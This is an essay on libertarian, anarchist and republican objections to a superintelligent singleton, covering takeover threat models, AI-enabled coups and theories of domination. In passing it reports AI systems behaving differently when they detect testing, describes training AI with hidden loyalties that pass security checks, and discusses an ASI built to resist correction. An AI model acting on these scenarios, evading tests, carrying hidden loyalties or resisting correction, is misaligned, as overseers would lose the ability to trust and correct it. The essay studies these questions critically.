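# Personal freedom and the power of a superintelligent singleton: libertarian and anarchist objections, replies and alternatives

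## Singletons and the meanings of freedom

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency could be a government, but much of the recent interest in the idea comes from the possibility that it would be a superintelligence, or a few people in command of one. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

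Libertarians, anarchists and republican philosophers object that even a benevolent superintelligent singleton would leave people less free, because nobody could resist, replace or escape it. Defenders answer that once technologies become dangerous enough, only a single final authority can protect people from one another. Both sides use the words "singleton" and "freedom", each of which can mean several things.

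### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the agency at the top of a singleton two powers: it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. No government in history has had the first power in full, since states fall to invasions, coups and revolutions. Much of the argument about freedom depends on the fact that both powers are abilities, which an agency can have without using.

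A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. It could also be an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it became superintelligent and took over the world.

The oddest example of a singleton has no ruler. It is a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who keeps it, everyone else does better by joining than by staying out, so it spreads to everybody. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society towards common goals. This ought to trouble anarchists, who have often hoped that shared custom could replace the state. Even without a central police force, a dissenter could not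 escape a universal, self-enforcing code by moving elsewhere.

A world government is therefore only one of many types of singleton, and some world governments would not be singletons under Bostrom's definition. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, and a world federation too weak to stop a large member from seceding presumably would not qualify either.

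A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its goals by voting. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise leaving people alone. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative or prone to meddling just because large human bureaucracies are. The entry *Singleton* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, makes a similar point about micromanagement but notes that even a hands-off singleton would have the drawback of removing the choice between ruling systems.

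Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Part of the evidence is a long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The trend has had reversals, such as the break-up of the European empires, which multiplied the number of sovereign states. Merging into larger units also falls short of merging into one. Some technologies work against central control, as Bostrom says of cryptography. Others, such as surveillance, could make a singleton permanent once it had formed. Writers on AI call it lock-in when an arrangement becomes practically impossible to change.

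### How a superintelligence could become one

The usual account begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build systems that are even better at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that world research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times more computing power in notable frontier training runs, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold, and techniques applied after training add perhaps another factor of three. While AI does only a small share of research, this growth has little effect on total research effort. Once AI labour rivals human labour, the total grows at closer to the AI rate. MacAskill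 and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would then probably fit into less than ten years.

The next step is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to defeat all opposition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning of people who expect this outcome. They argue that when AI does the research, whoever has the best AI makes the fastest progress, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile shields that undo nuclear deterrence. It can then shut down every rival AI programme by threat or by force, which would give it something very close to Bostrom's two powers.

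Katja Grace (2014), summarizing the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 7*, gives some historical cases in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its followers. If a century of progress took a decade, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. That is a large lead, but it hardly seems enough to disarm a nuclear power. The argument needs either a burst of progress faster than that or a longer head start.

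The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, doubted that either was likely. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That figure depends heavily on the budget, so a company spending a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump. One reader replied that a project would not need to outproduce everyone if it could steal or only had to overpower the main armies.

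The military step is also open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent, and other analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2026) lists "not much" among the things that might happen after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Bottlenecks could slow progress, and competitors could soon catch up.

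Extreme capability alone does not make a singleton. If thousands of firms and governments each ran their own copies of the best AI, those copies might together far outperform humanity while working for many different owners. Grace regards this kind of distribution as the usual outcome for new technologies. If several of those owners were independent powers and none could overrule all the others, the result would be a multipolar world.

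As of late 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence. AI coding agents do a crucial part of the engineering of new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. The most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they do.

### Who would hold the power

Arguments about AI and freedom often run together three situations that call for different remedies:

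1. A machine rules.
2. People rule through an obedient machine.
3. A human body controls all such machines.

Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with superintelligence could turn the present anarchy among nations into a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could itself rule at the top. People might also deliberately give a machine authority because they trusted it more than they trusted each other.

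To rule through a superintelligence, someone must be able to keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues find that this assumption separates experts who expect one state or company to dominate the world from experts who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, offers no protection against the makers and, if anything, lets them rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

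*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats the two separately. Surveillance, prediction and automated decisions can shift power towards the people who run the systems, even when the systems do exactly what those people intend. The paper also argues, fairly, that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power should explain why the available means of correction would fail. If anyone ever acquired the power to suppress every threat to their own supremacy, that would explain the failure.

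People who propose putting a single human body in control usually fear one of the other two outcomes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) calls for one international facility with a monopoly on developing advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026, makes a more limited proposal for at least a short-term monopoly, arranged so that no single country controls superintelligence, to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop everyone, including those two countries, from advancing towards superintelligence.

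None of these bodies is formally a singleton, because a monopoly on one technology brings no authority over taxes or borders. But if superintelligence does confer a decisive advantage, the body that controls the only superintelligence could acquire those other powers, and so could a faction that captured the body. The three situations can also turn into one another less visibly. For example, rulers who follow a machine's advice on every question may keep their titles long after the machine has started making the decisions.

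### Negative liberty, positive liberty and non-domination

Philosophers test theories of freedom with the old example of a slave whose kind master has every right to whip him or order him about but never interferes with him. They ask whether the slave is free.

If freedom is the absence of interference by others, he is free, or very nearly so. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). The wider the area in which nobody interferes with a person, the freer that person is. Berlin accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom and a democracy could take much of it away, because "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" are separate questions.

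Positive liberty is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* entry describes it as taking control of one's life and realising one's fundamental purposes, and notes that writers sometimes ascribe it to communities as well as to individuals. The slave has this liberty only partly, because he may plan his days sensibly and control his passions, but the terms on which he does so depend on another man's will.

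Berlin thought this ideal easy to abuse. People start from the modest claim that one may sometimes coerce a person for a good he would pursue himself if he were better informed. They abuse the ideal when they add that his "real" self already wills that good, so nobody is coercing him at all. A superintelligence might well know people's interests better than they do. That would strengthen the first claim but not the second, though it would make the two easier to confuse.

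On the republican view, the slave is unfree. Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, and the master has that power even when he doesn't use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry develops the example with a slave who gradually learns his master's moods, keeps on his good side, and so suffers less interference each year. Anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to say that this slave's freedom is growing, though to many people he seems only to be getting better at being a slave.

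Berlin's wording is hard to apply to a machine ruler. He held that a person lacks political liberty only when other human beings stand in the way, so lameness and ignorance don't count. On a strict reading, a superintelligence that blocked every road out of town would no more take away political liberty than bad weather would. Berlin did count obstacles that humans create indirectly or unintentionally, so one could trace the interference back to the designers. It seems simpler to let "others" include any agent that chooses what to prevent, and both critics and defenders of a machine singleton generally talk that way.

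### The political schools

Classical liberals such as John Locke, Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill want government under law, with a protected area of private life that no authority may enter. They accept that law must restrain some people so that others can be free, but they disagree about where the boundary of the protected area should be. Berlin calls several of them "libertarians", so the word may not have its modern meaning in older texts.

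Libertarians in the modern sense begin with self-ownership, the claim that each person has full rights over their own body and labour. They hold that using force on someone who hasn't attacked or defrauded anyone violates those rights, and many think ordinary taxation does too. Many accept at most a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else. Some reject even that and would have private firms sell protection.

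Anarchists reject the state, but they disagree mainly over property. Individualist anarchists, such as the nineteenth-century American Benjamin Tucker, object to a monopoly on force that nobody individually agreed to, but accept markets and private possessions. Social anarchists, such as Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin, see the owner's power over the worker as another form of rule. They want common ownership and free federations of self-governing communities, so they would object to a company that ruled through superintelligent machines even if it had bought them all fairly.

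Republicans in the philosophical sense, which is unrelated to the American party, look back to Machiavelli and the seventeenth-century English writer James Harrington. Their best-known living representatives are Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit. They accept an active government and many laws, so long as effective rules or the citizens themselves control how the government uses its power. They also worry about domination by private parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of domination, traces the distinction between *imperium*, domination by the state, and *dominium*, domination by private parties, to Roman republicanism. An AI company that gained a decisive strategic advantage would start as a private dominator but become something like a state.

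The schools therefore rank Bostrom's singletons differently. One singleton might be a world republic that taxes and regulates heavily under its citizens' control, and another might be a machine that nobody controls and that hardly ever acts. A libertarian who counts only interference as a loss of freedom has reason to prefer the machine. A republican has reason to prefer the republic, and an anarchist of either kind would refuse both.

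## Why power outside a person's control is held to threaten freedom

Libertarians, anarchists and republicans disagree about property and about the state, but their arguments against a superintelligent singleton have a common core:

1. A superintelligent singleton, or whoever commands it, could override the choices of any person.
2. No individual could control it or resist it.
3. Anyone subject to power of that kind is unfree, or sooner or later will be.
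4. So everyone under a superintelligent singleton is unfree, or sooner or later will be.

The first premise follows almost directly from the two powers that define a singleton. The second premise is about individuals, so it applies even to Bostrom's democratic world republic, whose citizens could control their government together but not individually. A critic who wants to exempt the republic from the objection has to change "no individual" to "no individual or group", while anarchists leave the premise as it stands.

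Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which people believe for different reasons. Some predict that anyone with such power will abuse it. Others hold that nobody may rule a person who hasn't agreed to it, so even a well-behaved ruler wrongs that person from the first day. Republican theorists appeal to non-domination, which a person lacks under a master who could interfere at will, even if the master never does. A ruler who never abused anyone would prove the prediction wrong without answering the objection about consent. That objection would be met if people freely agreed to be ruled, though their agreement wouldn't prevent abuse.

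### The prediction of abuse

In the seventeenth century, defenders of absolute monarchy granted that subjects needed laws and judges to protect them from one another, but thought the king had to stand above the law. John Locke replied, in section 93 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that people would have to be very foolish to guard themselves against polecats and foxes and yet be "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Critics of a singleton can argue in much the same way that an agency that promises to stop terrorists with engineered viruses or states with drone swarms would be more dangerous than they are.

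Locke backed the joke with an argument that two people with no common judge to settle their disputes are still in a state of nature, meaning life without government. An absolute prince has no judge above him, so he and each of his subjects are in a state of nature towards one another. The subject is worse off than someone in the wilderness, who may at least decide for himself when he has been wronged and fight back as best he can. The prince has an army and forbids his subjects to do either.

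The comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because the two sides dispute whether an all-powerful ruler must behave like a lion. That prediction needs evidence about what rulers actually do. And if the foxes became able to kill everybody, a sensible person might prefer to risk the lion.

The usual evidence is historical. Lord Acton, a Victorian historian, wrote in an 1887 letter that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He was complaining that the historian Mandell Creighton judged popes and kings more gently than he judged other people. Acton thought any presumption should be against the powerful and grow with their power.

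The reign of Leopold II of Belgium is close to a natural experiment. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who had to work with a parliament, and he did his subjects no great harm. In the Congo Free State he held absolute power from 1885 to 1908. His agents forced people to gather rubber on pain of mutilation or death, and by many estimates millions died. Racism and the profits from rubber also separated the two cases, so absolute power may not be the only cause, but the king's temperament can't explain the difference because the same man ruled both.

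Public choice theory, the economic study of politics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found, leads to a similar warning without assuming that power changes people. Its premise is that officials care about their own income, careers and favourite causes about as much as shopkeepers and customers do. On this view, officials serve the public to the extent that elections, courts and competitors give them reason to. If those constraints disappear, ordinary self-interest is enough to produce abuse.

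No ruler in any of this evidence was as secure as a singleton would be. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance. Real tyrants worried about assassins, generals and neighbouring kings, and did many of their worst deeds out of fear, so a ruler with nothing to fear might be kinder. Locke dismissed such hopes, writing that anyone who thinks absolute power "purifies men's blood" need only read history. The history he knew contained no perfectly safe kings, so it can't quite refute the hope. But fear explains a purge of generals much better than it explains the killings in the Congo, where Leopold had little to fear from his agents' victims.

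### Whether power would corrupt a machine

The evidence is also entirely about human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making superintelligent AI safe, based a reply on this fact. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treats selfishness as a product of evolution. In a small band of early humans, a leader who used his position to feed his relatives and win mates left more descendants than one who didn't. Sincerely believing that he would rule for everyone's good also helped a would-be leader, because sincere people are more convincing than liars. Humans therefore tend to seek power for what they think are good reasons and then misuse it.

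An AI has no such ancestors, so there is no reason to expect it to become a tyrant unless something in its design or development makes it selfish. Yudkowsky thought that stories about robots rebelling against their makers reflect the social instincts of human storytellers. He also thought it cautious to assume that nobody could forcibly restrain an advanced AI. He thus accepted something close to the first two premises and relied on the AI's character to keep everyone safe.

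The reply is a good reason not to apply Acton's claim about kings directly to machines. But it doesn't make a machine ruler safe, because an AI could take power without any taste for it. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might therefore seize control to achieve it, and the people it overruled would lose just as much as if it had enjoyed power.

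Yudkowsky was also writing about minds whose motives programmers would carefully design. Today's leading systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people who seek power and abuse it. Experiments are needed to find out whether these systems pick up the same habits, because the evolutionary argument can't settle it.

### People at the controls

Even a machine with no selfish motives might take its orders from selfish people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, argues that a single person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

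Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed a great deal of help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the offices running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed to take over the Soviet Union partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

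- A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that one person.
- The head of an AI project could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him. The systems would pass security tests, go into service in the armed forces, and act for him when the time came.
- A few insiders could keep for themselves an AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build up their power until they could take over.

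The study recommends that developers write and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. These measures depend on someone having enough power to enforce them, so they have to be in place before one group pulls ahead. No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the study can show only that one looks possible.

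In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within the next five years at perhaps 50%. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power might not require a coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Hadshar doubts checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speeds, will still work against vast AI workforces.

The people who might control a superintelligence are already few. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Market share is far from control of a superintelligence, but these figures suggest where such control would start.

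Michael Dickens (2026), in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, argues that the result would be much the same whoever built artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. Dickens assumes that alignment has succeeded and imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first ASI, and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats them, and if Congress orders the agency to hand the system over, the agency refuses. From then on, elections and rights survive only as long as whoever controls the ASI allows them to.

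Dickens sees two possible ways out. In one, AI improves slowly, many different parties control each generation, and no new generation is strong enough to beat all the copies of the last one. In the other, the superintelligence refuses any order that would violate civil liberties. Its makers would have to build it to resist correction on this subject, so any mistake in its idea of liberty would be permanent. It might also lock in liberal democracy before people found better forms of government. Dickens writes that he cares much less about voting than about property rights and individual liberties, which puts his concern close to Berlin's idea of negative liberty.

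One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay called the "strong default" an overstatement. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing one another, and this looks more likely to produce a messy multipolar world than a monopoly. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable governments there. People once drew similar conclusions from nuclear weapons, but no world dictatorship followed. Insiders may also defect, leak or sabotage when their boss tries to seize power.

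The large number of rivals is the best of these objections, because a project with real rivals has no decisive strategic advantage. The comparison with the wars is weaker, because the United States couldn't find enough reliable local police, officials and informers in those countries, and advanced AI might do that work. The hope that insiders will defect has the same weakness if AI systems have taken over their jobs. Dickens's conclusion is hard to avoid if one project gains a decisive advantage, but that assumption is far from certain.

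### Ruling without agreement

The argument from consent doesn't depend on how the ruler will behave. Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. He allowed any group to form a government by unanimous agreement, after which the majority could bind all its members. He thought this injured no one else, because people who stayed out kept the liberty they had in the state of nature. Nobody can stay out of a singleton that covers the whole world, so unless everyone agrees to it, it rules some people without their consent.

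The American philosopher Robert Nozick took a stricter view than Locke of what majorities may do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on him, he held that only a minimal state is legitimate. Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, a short passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks the reader to imagine being a slave whose position improves in stages:

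1. A brutal master beats you whenever he likes.
2. He becomes kinder, beats you only for breaking stated rules, and gives you some free time.
3. He has a group of slaves and shares things out among them fairly, considering their needs and merits.
4. He requires three days of work a week and leaves you the other four.
5. He lets you work for wages wherever you like, as long as you send him three-sevenths of your pay. He can change that share, recall you in an emergency, and forbid dangerous activities such as mountain climbing or smoking.
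6. He lets his 10,000 slaves, all except you, vote on how much of everyone's earnings to take, how to spend it, and what to forbid you to do.
7. The 10,000 let you join their discussions, though you still have no vote.
8. They let you mark a ballot, which they will open only if they split 5,000 to 5,000. This has never happened.
9. They count your vote along with theirs. It changes the result only if they are exactly tied.

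Nozick then asks which of these steps ended the slavery. The last stage looks very much like citizenship in a democracy, with taxes, laws and one vote each. If no step did, he implies, the citizen of a democracy is also a slave, with 10,000 people as the master instead of one.

The final gift is small. If each of the other 10,000 voters tossed a coin, the chance of an exact tie would be about √(2/(π × 10,000)), or 0.8%. If each were 55% likely to vote the same way, the chance would be close to zero. In a world republic with five billion voters, even coin-tossing would give a person only about one chance in 90,000 of deciding a vote. Essential Scholars (2023), in a guide to Nozick's work, similarly concludes that it doesn't help a person much to "have a say" when only the majority's decision counts. It draws this lesson from his companion fable of "demoktesis", in which people sell shares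 in themselves until everybody partly owns everybody else.

The tale is less conclusive than it seems. The lack of a single step that frees the slave doesn't prove that the slave is never free, just as heaps of sand exist even though no single grain turns a few grains into a heap. By the ninth stage the other 10,000 are also bound by the vote, unlike an ordinary master, who doesn't have to obey his own orders. Most democrats would also want a list of matters that no majority may decide and a right to leave, and the tale includes neither.

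Those two additions are difficult to build into a singleton. It could publish a list of rights, but only it could enforce them against itself. It could hardly let anyone leave for a place beyond its power and still be a singleton. A superintelligence with no use for human labour might go beyond the fourth stage and give its subjects all seven days of the week to themselves, but Nozick's question would still apply.

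Other writers attack the idea that people have already agreed to their governments. Lysander Spooner, an American lawyer, abolitionist and individualist anarchist, argued in *No Treason* (1867–70) that the US Constitution could at most have bound the people who agreed to it, all of whom were long dead. He held that paying taxes doesn't prove consent, because the government punishes those who don't pay, and that voting doesn't either, because a man living under a government he never chose may vote only to defend himself from other voters. Lock-in would make the problem of being bound by the dead much worse, because one generation could set the world's constitution for all later generations.

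In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a villager who locks up thieves in his basement, then bills his neighbours and threatens to lock them up too if they don't pay. Nearly everyone would say he had no right to do this. Huemer asks what gives a government the right, and rejects the usual answer that people consent by staying where they are. He argues that an agreement counts only if people have a reasonable way to opt out and aren't treated as having agreed when they openly say they don't. Existing states do badly by this test. A singleton would do worse, because even people who could afford to emigrate would be unable to.

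Huemer accepts that an emergency can justify force. In a sinking lifeboat, one passenger may threaten the others to make them bail water, but may not use the same threat to take their money. Any other passenger would have the same limited right. If that is correct, a deadly danger could justify a superintelligence in stopping a particular weapon without giving it general authority to rule.

The main difficulty with the argument from consent is that it leaves no existing government with a right to rule, as Spooner and Huemer accept. To anyone who thinks some governments do have that right, the argument looks more like a reason to doubt the strict theory of consent than to fear superintelligence in particular.

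### What a singleton would change

The core argument as a whole faces the same difficulty. Everyone already lives with powers they can't control or resist, such as their own state, foreign armies and central banks. If all such power made people unfree, a singleton would take away no freedom they still had. Critics who aren't anarchists therefore need to explain why a singleton would be worse than these powers.

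One answer is that power today is spread among many holders. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. In a sequel, *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* (2026), Dickens writes that the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, but that superintelligence could change this.

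When power is divided, a person wronged by their government may get help from a foreign newspaper, a foreign court or an enemy of that government. Like Locke's absolute prince, a global singleton would be the final judge of every complaint against itself, but a person it wronged would have no outside power to turn to.

People can also leave one power for another, and their leaving can restrain a ruler, as East Germany's government found when around three million people left before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Leaving is already close to impossible for many of the world's poor, so they would lose less if a singleton left no other power to move to.

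The deepest difference between existing rulers and a singleton is that existing rulers need people. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and gets the rest from the people he oppresses. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without violence. Many anarchists have built their strategy on this idea. Locke noted that self-interest can also protect the ruled, since even a selfish master keeps his animals from hurting one another because they work for his profit. A ruler whose police, soldiers and workers were all machines would need neither people's obedience nor the profit from their work.

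Goldstein and Salib doubt that rulers will become so independent. If citizens own the AI systems and the government depends on their taxes, the owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers go on strike today. New technologies might also make powerful weapons available to ordinary people, giving rulers more to fear from a revolt. The AI agents meant to replace human soldiers might have their own goals and bargain for them.

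These are good reasons to expect that advanced AI won't automatically produce a singleton. They are much less reassuring for people who already live under one, because a ruler with uncontested power could take over the machines that the strikers had shut down. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics might work very differently if the government owned a single dominant AI.

The critics can therefore narrow their second premise to a power that no individual or group can control, resist, leave or weaken by refusing to help. The argument then no longer applies to the Danish government, because Denmark has neighbouring states, its residents can emigrate and its civil servants can resign. Spooner and Huemer would consider this a defect, since they think the Danish government has no right to rule either.

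## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would still be a master

Suppose a superintelligence is kind and never does anything to people that they would object to, but nobody can control its power, resist it, escape it or weaken it by refusing to help. Republican theorists think these people have still lost their freedom, and most who argue this way draw on Philip Pettit.

### Pettit's account of domination

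Pettit takes the idea from Rome, where being free meant not depending on a master's will. His book *Republicanism* (1997) gives three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
2. it could use that capacity on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) uses "interference" to include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving or manipulating a person about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. A superintelligence that quietly steered people's beliefs about their options would therefore interfere with them even if it never used force.

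In the technical sense used here, power is arbitrary when its holder can use it or not at will and nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. The holder may still use it wisely. Readers often take "arbitrary" as a moral criticism, and in later work Pettit mostly writes of "uncontrolled" power instead.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells him to return it only 24 hours after being asked. If the drinker asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes but doesn't dominate him, because he is following the drinker's own instructions. If the friend keeps the key because he has privately decided that the drinker ought to cut down, he does dominate him, even though the cabinet stays locked in both cases.

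Pettit is not an anarchist. He thinks a law that interferes with citizens still leaves them free if they can effectively contest it through courts, elections, public argument and protest. Citizens should share this control equally, since anyone with a larger share would dominate the others. These channels depend on the people's readiness to resist a government that ignores them. Without it, the government would listen only because it chose to.

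Pettit asks for protection only in the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts, which everyone can enjoy at the same time. This protection needn't be complete. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without any good reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power to interfere.

The test concerns people's reasons rather than their feelings. A timid person may be afraid of someone harmless, and a brave slave may never bow. If someone learns only years later that another person had power over them, Pettit would say they were unfree all along. Bostrom's almost undetectable singleton could therefore make everyone unfree without anyone noticing.

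### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers took over, people would live only because the machines allowed it, and that with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, objects even to this lucky outcome. He argues that a dog with the run of the house still runs about only because its owner allows it, and that people under a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position.

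Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets out the argument in steps. In slightly simpler form, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must have nobody who dominates them.
3. Anything able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to do this.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

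Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would still be a master even if it only carried out human wishes. People would debate and decide, and the AI would find the most efficient way to carry out their decisions, like a civil service under a parliament. He grants that AI can often be a useful tool of this kind. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if its holder has to listen to people's reasons, and people can stop the holder when its own reasons fail to convince them. People can, as a last resort, stop a government by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could defeat any such attempt, so it would carry out people's wishes only for as long as it chose to.

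Sparrow then considers an AI guaranteed never to turn on people, because it begins with a desire to serve them and would never want to change that desire. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. But he argues that people would remain subject to the machine's will, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to act against their interests, presumably by making it unable ever to want to.

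He doubts that anyone could build such a machine. It might not count as an agent if its makers had fixed what it could desire, and they probably couldn't impose those limits on something much cleverer than themselves. A fixed idea of human interests could also differ from what people wanted.

Sparrow expects people to fail the eyeball test as well. They would try to please the machine, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might react. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

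### "Would not" and "could not"

The argument depends on the difference between a ruler who would not interfere and one who could not. Simpson describes a test for this difference that the philosopher Niko Kolodny proposed on the republicans' behalf but did not endorse. The test is whether interference would happen if the powerful party wanted to interfere and everything else, including what everyone else wants, stayed the same as far as possible. If it would, that party has power over the other.

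A kind slave-owner has such power, because only his kindness protects the slave, and so does Sparrow's friendly superintelligence. But it is more natural to imagine a change of heart in the slave-owner. Human beings lose their tempers, get into debt, or die and leave their slaves to their sons. If a machine's design really ruled out any change in what it wanted, imagining that it wanted to interfere would be a little like imagining that a river wanted to drown someone, and nobody thinks a river dominates the people it can drown.

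Pettit usually insists that the limits on a dominator must come from outside, but Simpson notes that Pettit also counts an inner limit if it disables the person as a phobia does. A burglar who is terrified of heights can't climb to an upstairs window, however much he wants the jewels inside. Someone who merely thinks burglary is wrong can climb up and might one day do so.

If a machine is friendly because it wants people to flourish, its friendliness is like a conscience, and for Pettit even a strong conscience isn't enough to prevent domination. But a machine designed with a block that stopped it from coercing people, even when its other goals favoured coercion, would be closer to the phobia, and Pettit's theory seems to allow that it would not dominate anyone. Sparrow's case against it would then rest on his doubts that it could exist.

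The doubt about agency is the weaker one. Luck points out that most people are incapable of forming a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less of an agent. The stronger doubt is whether engineers could put a reliable block into a mind they didn't understand. If they could remove the block, they would hold the power themselves, but if nobody could remove it, any mistake in it would be permanent.

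Republicans may also disagree about whether such a block would be enough. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, note that some republicans require the person at risk to control the power over them, directly or indirectly, while others accept well-designed legal or constitutional limits. A permanent block would work like a constitution that nobody could amend. It might satisfy the second group, but people born a century later would hardly control it.

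### Motives as solid as physical law

Eliezer Yudkowsky had met a version of this objection more than twenty years earlier, while defending the Sysop on a mailing list. The Sysop was his idea of a friendly superintelligence that would prevent people from harming one another. The writer Damien Broderick had suggested names for it such as "Custodian" and "Steward", but found the idea offensive whatever it was called.

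In reply, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, attributed such objections to a human phobia of minds. People sensibly fear human minds, the only kind they have ever had to deal with, but he argued that they extend this fear to every possible mind. He compared two worlds in which nobody could hurt you without your consent, one protected by unthinking rules built into the environment and the other by a superintelligence with no wish to boss you around. People feel threatened only in the second, though they may be equally safe in both. He wrote that superintelligent motivations "can be just as solid and impartial as physical law".

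He added that if the machine had no interest in your sex life, your midnight meetings might as well take place beyond the reach of light from the solar system. He asked what difference it could make, except to human psychology.

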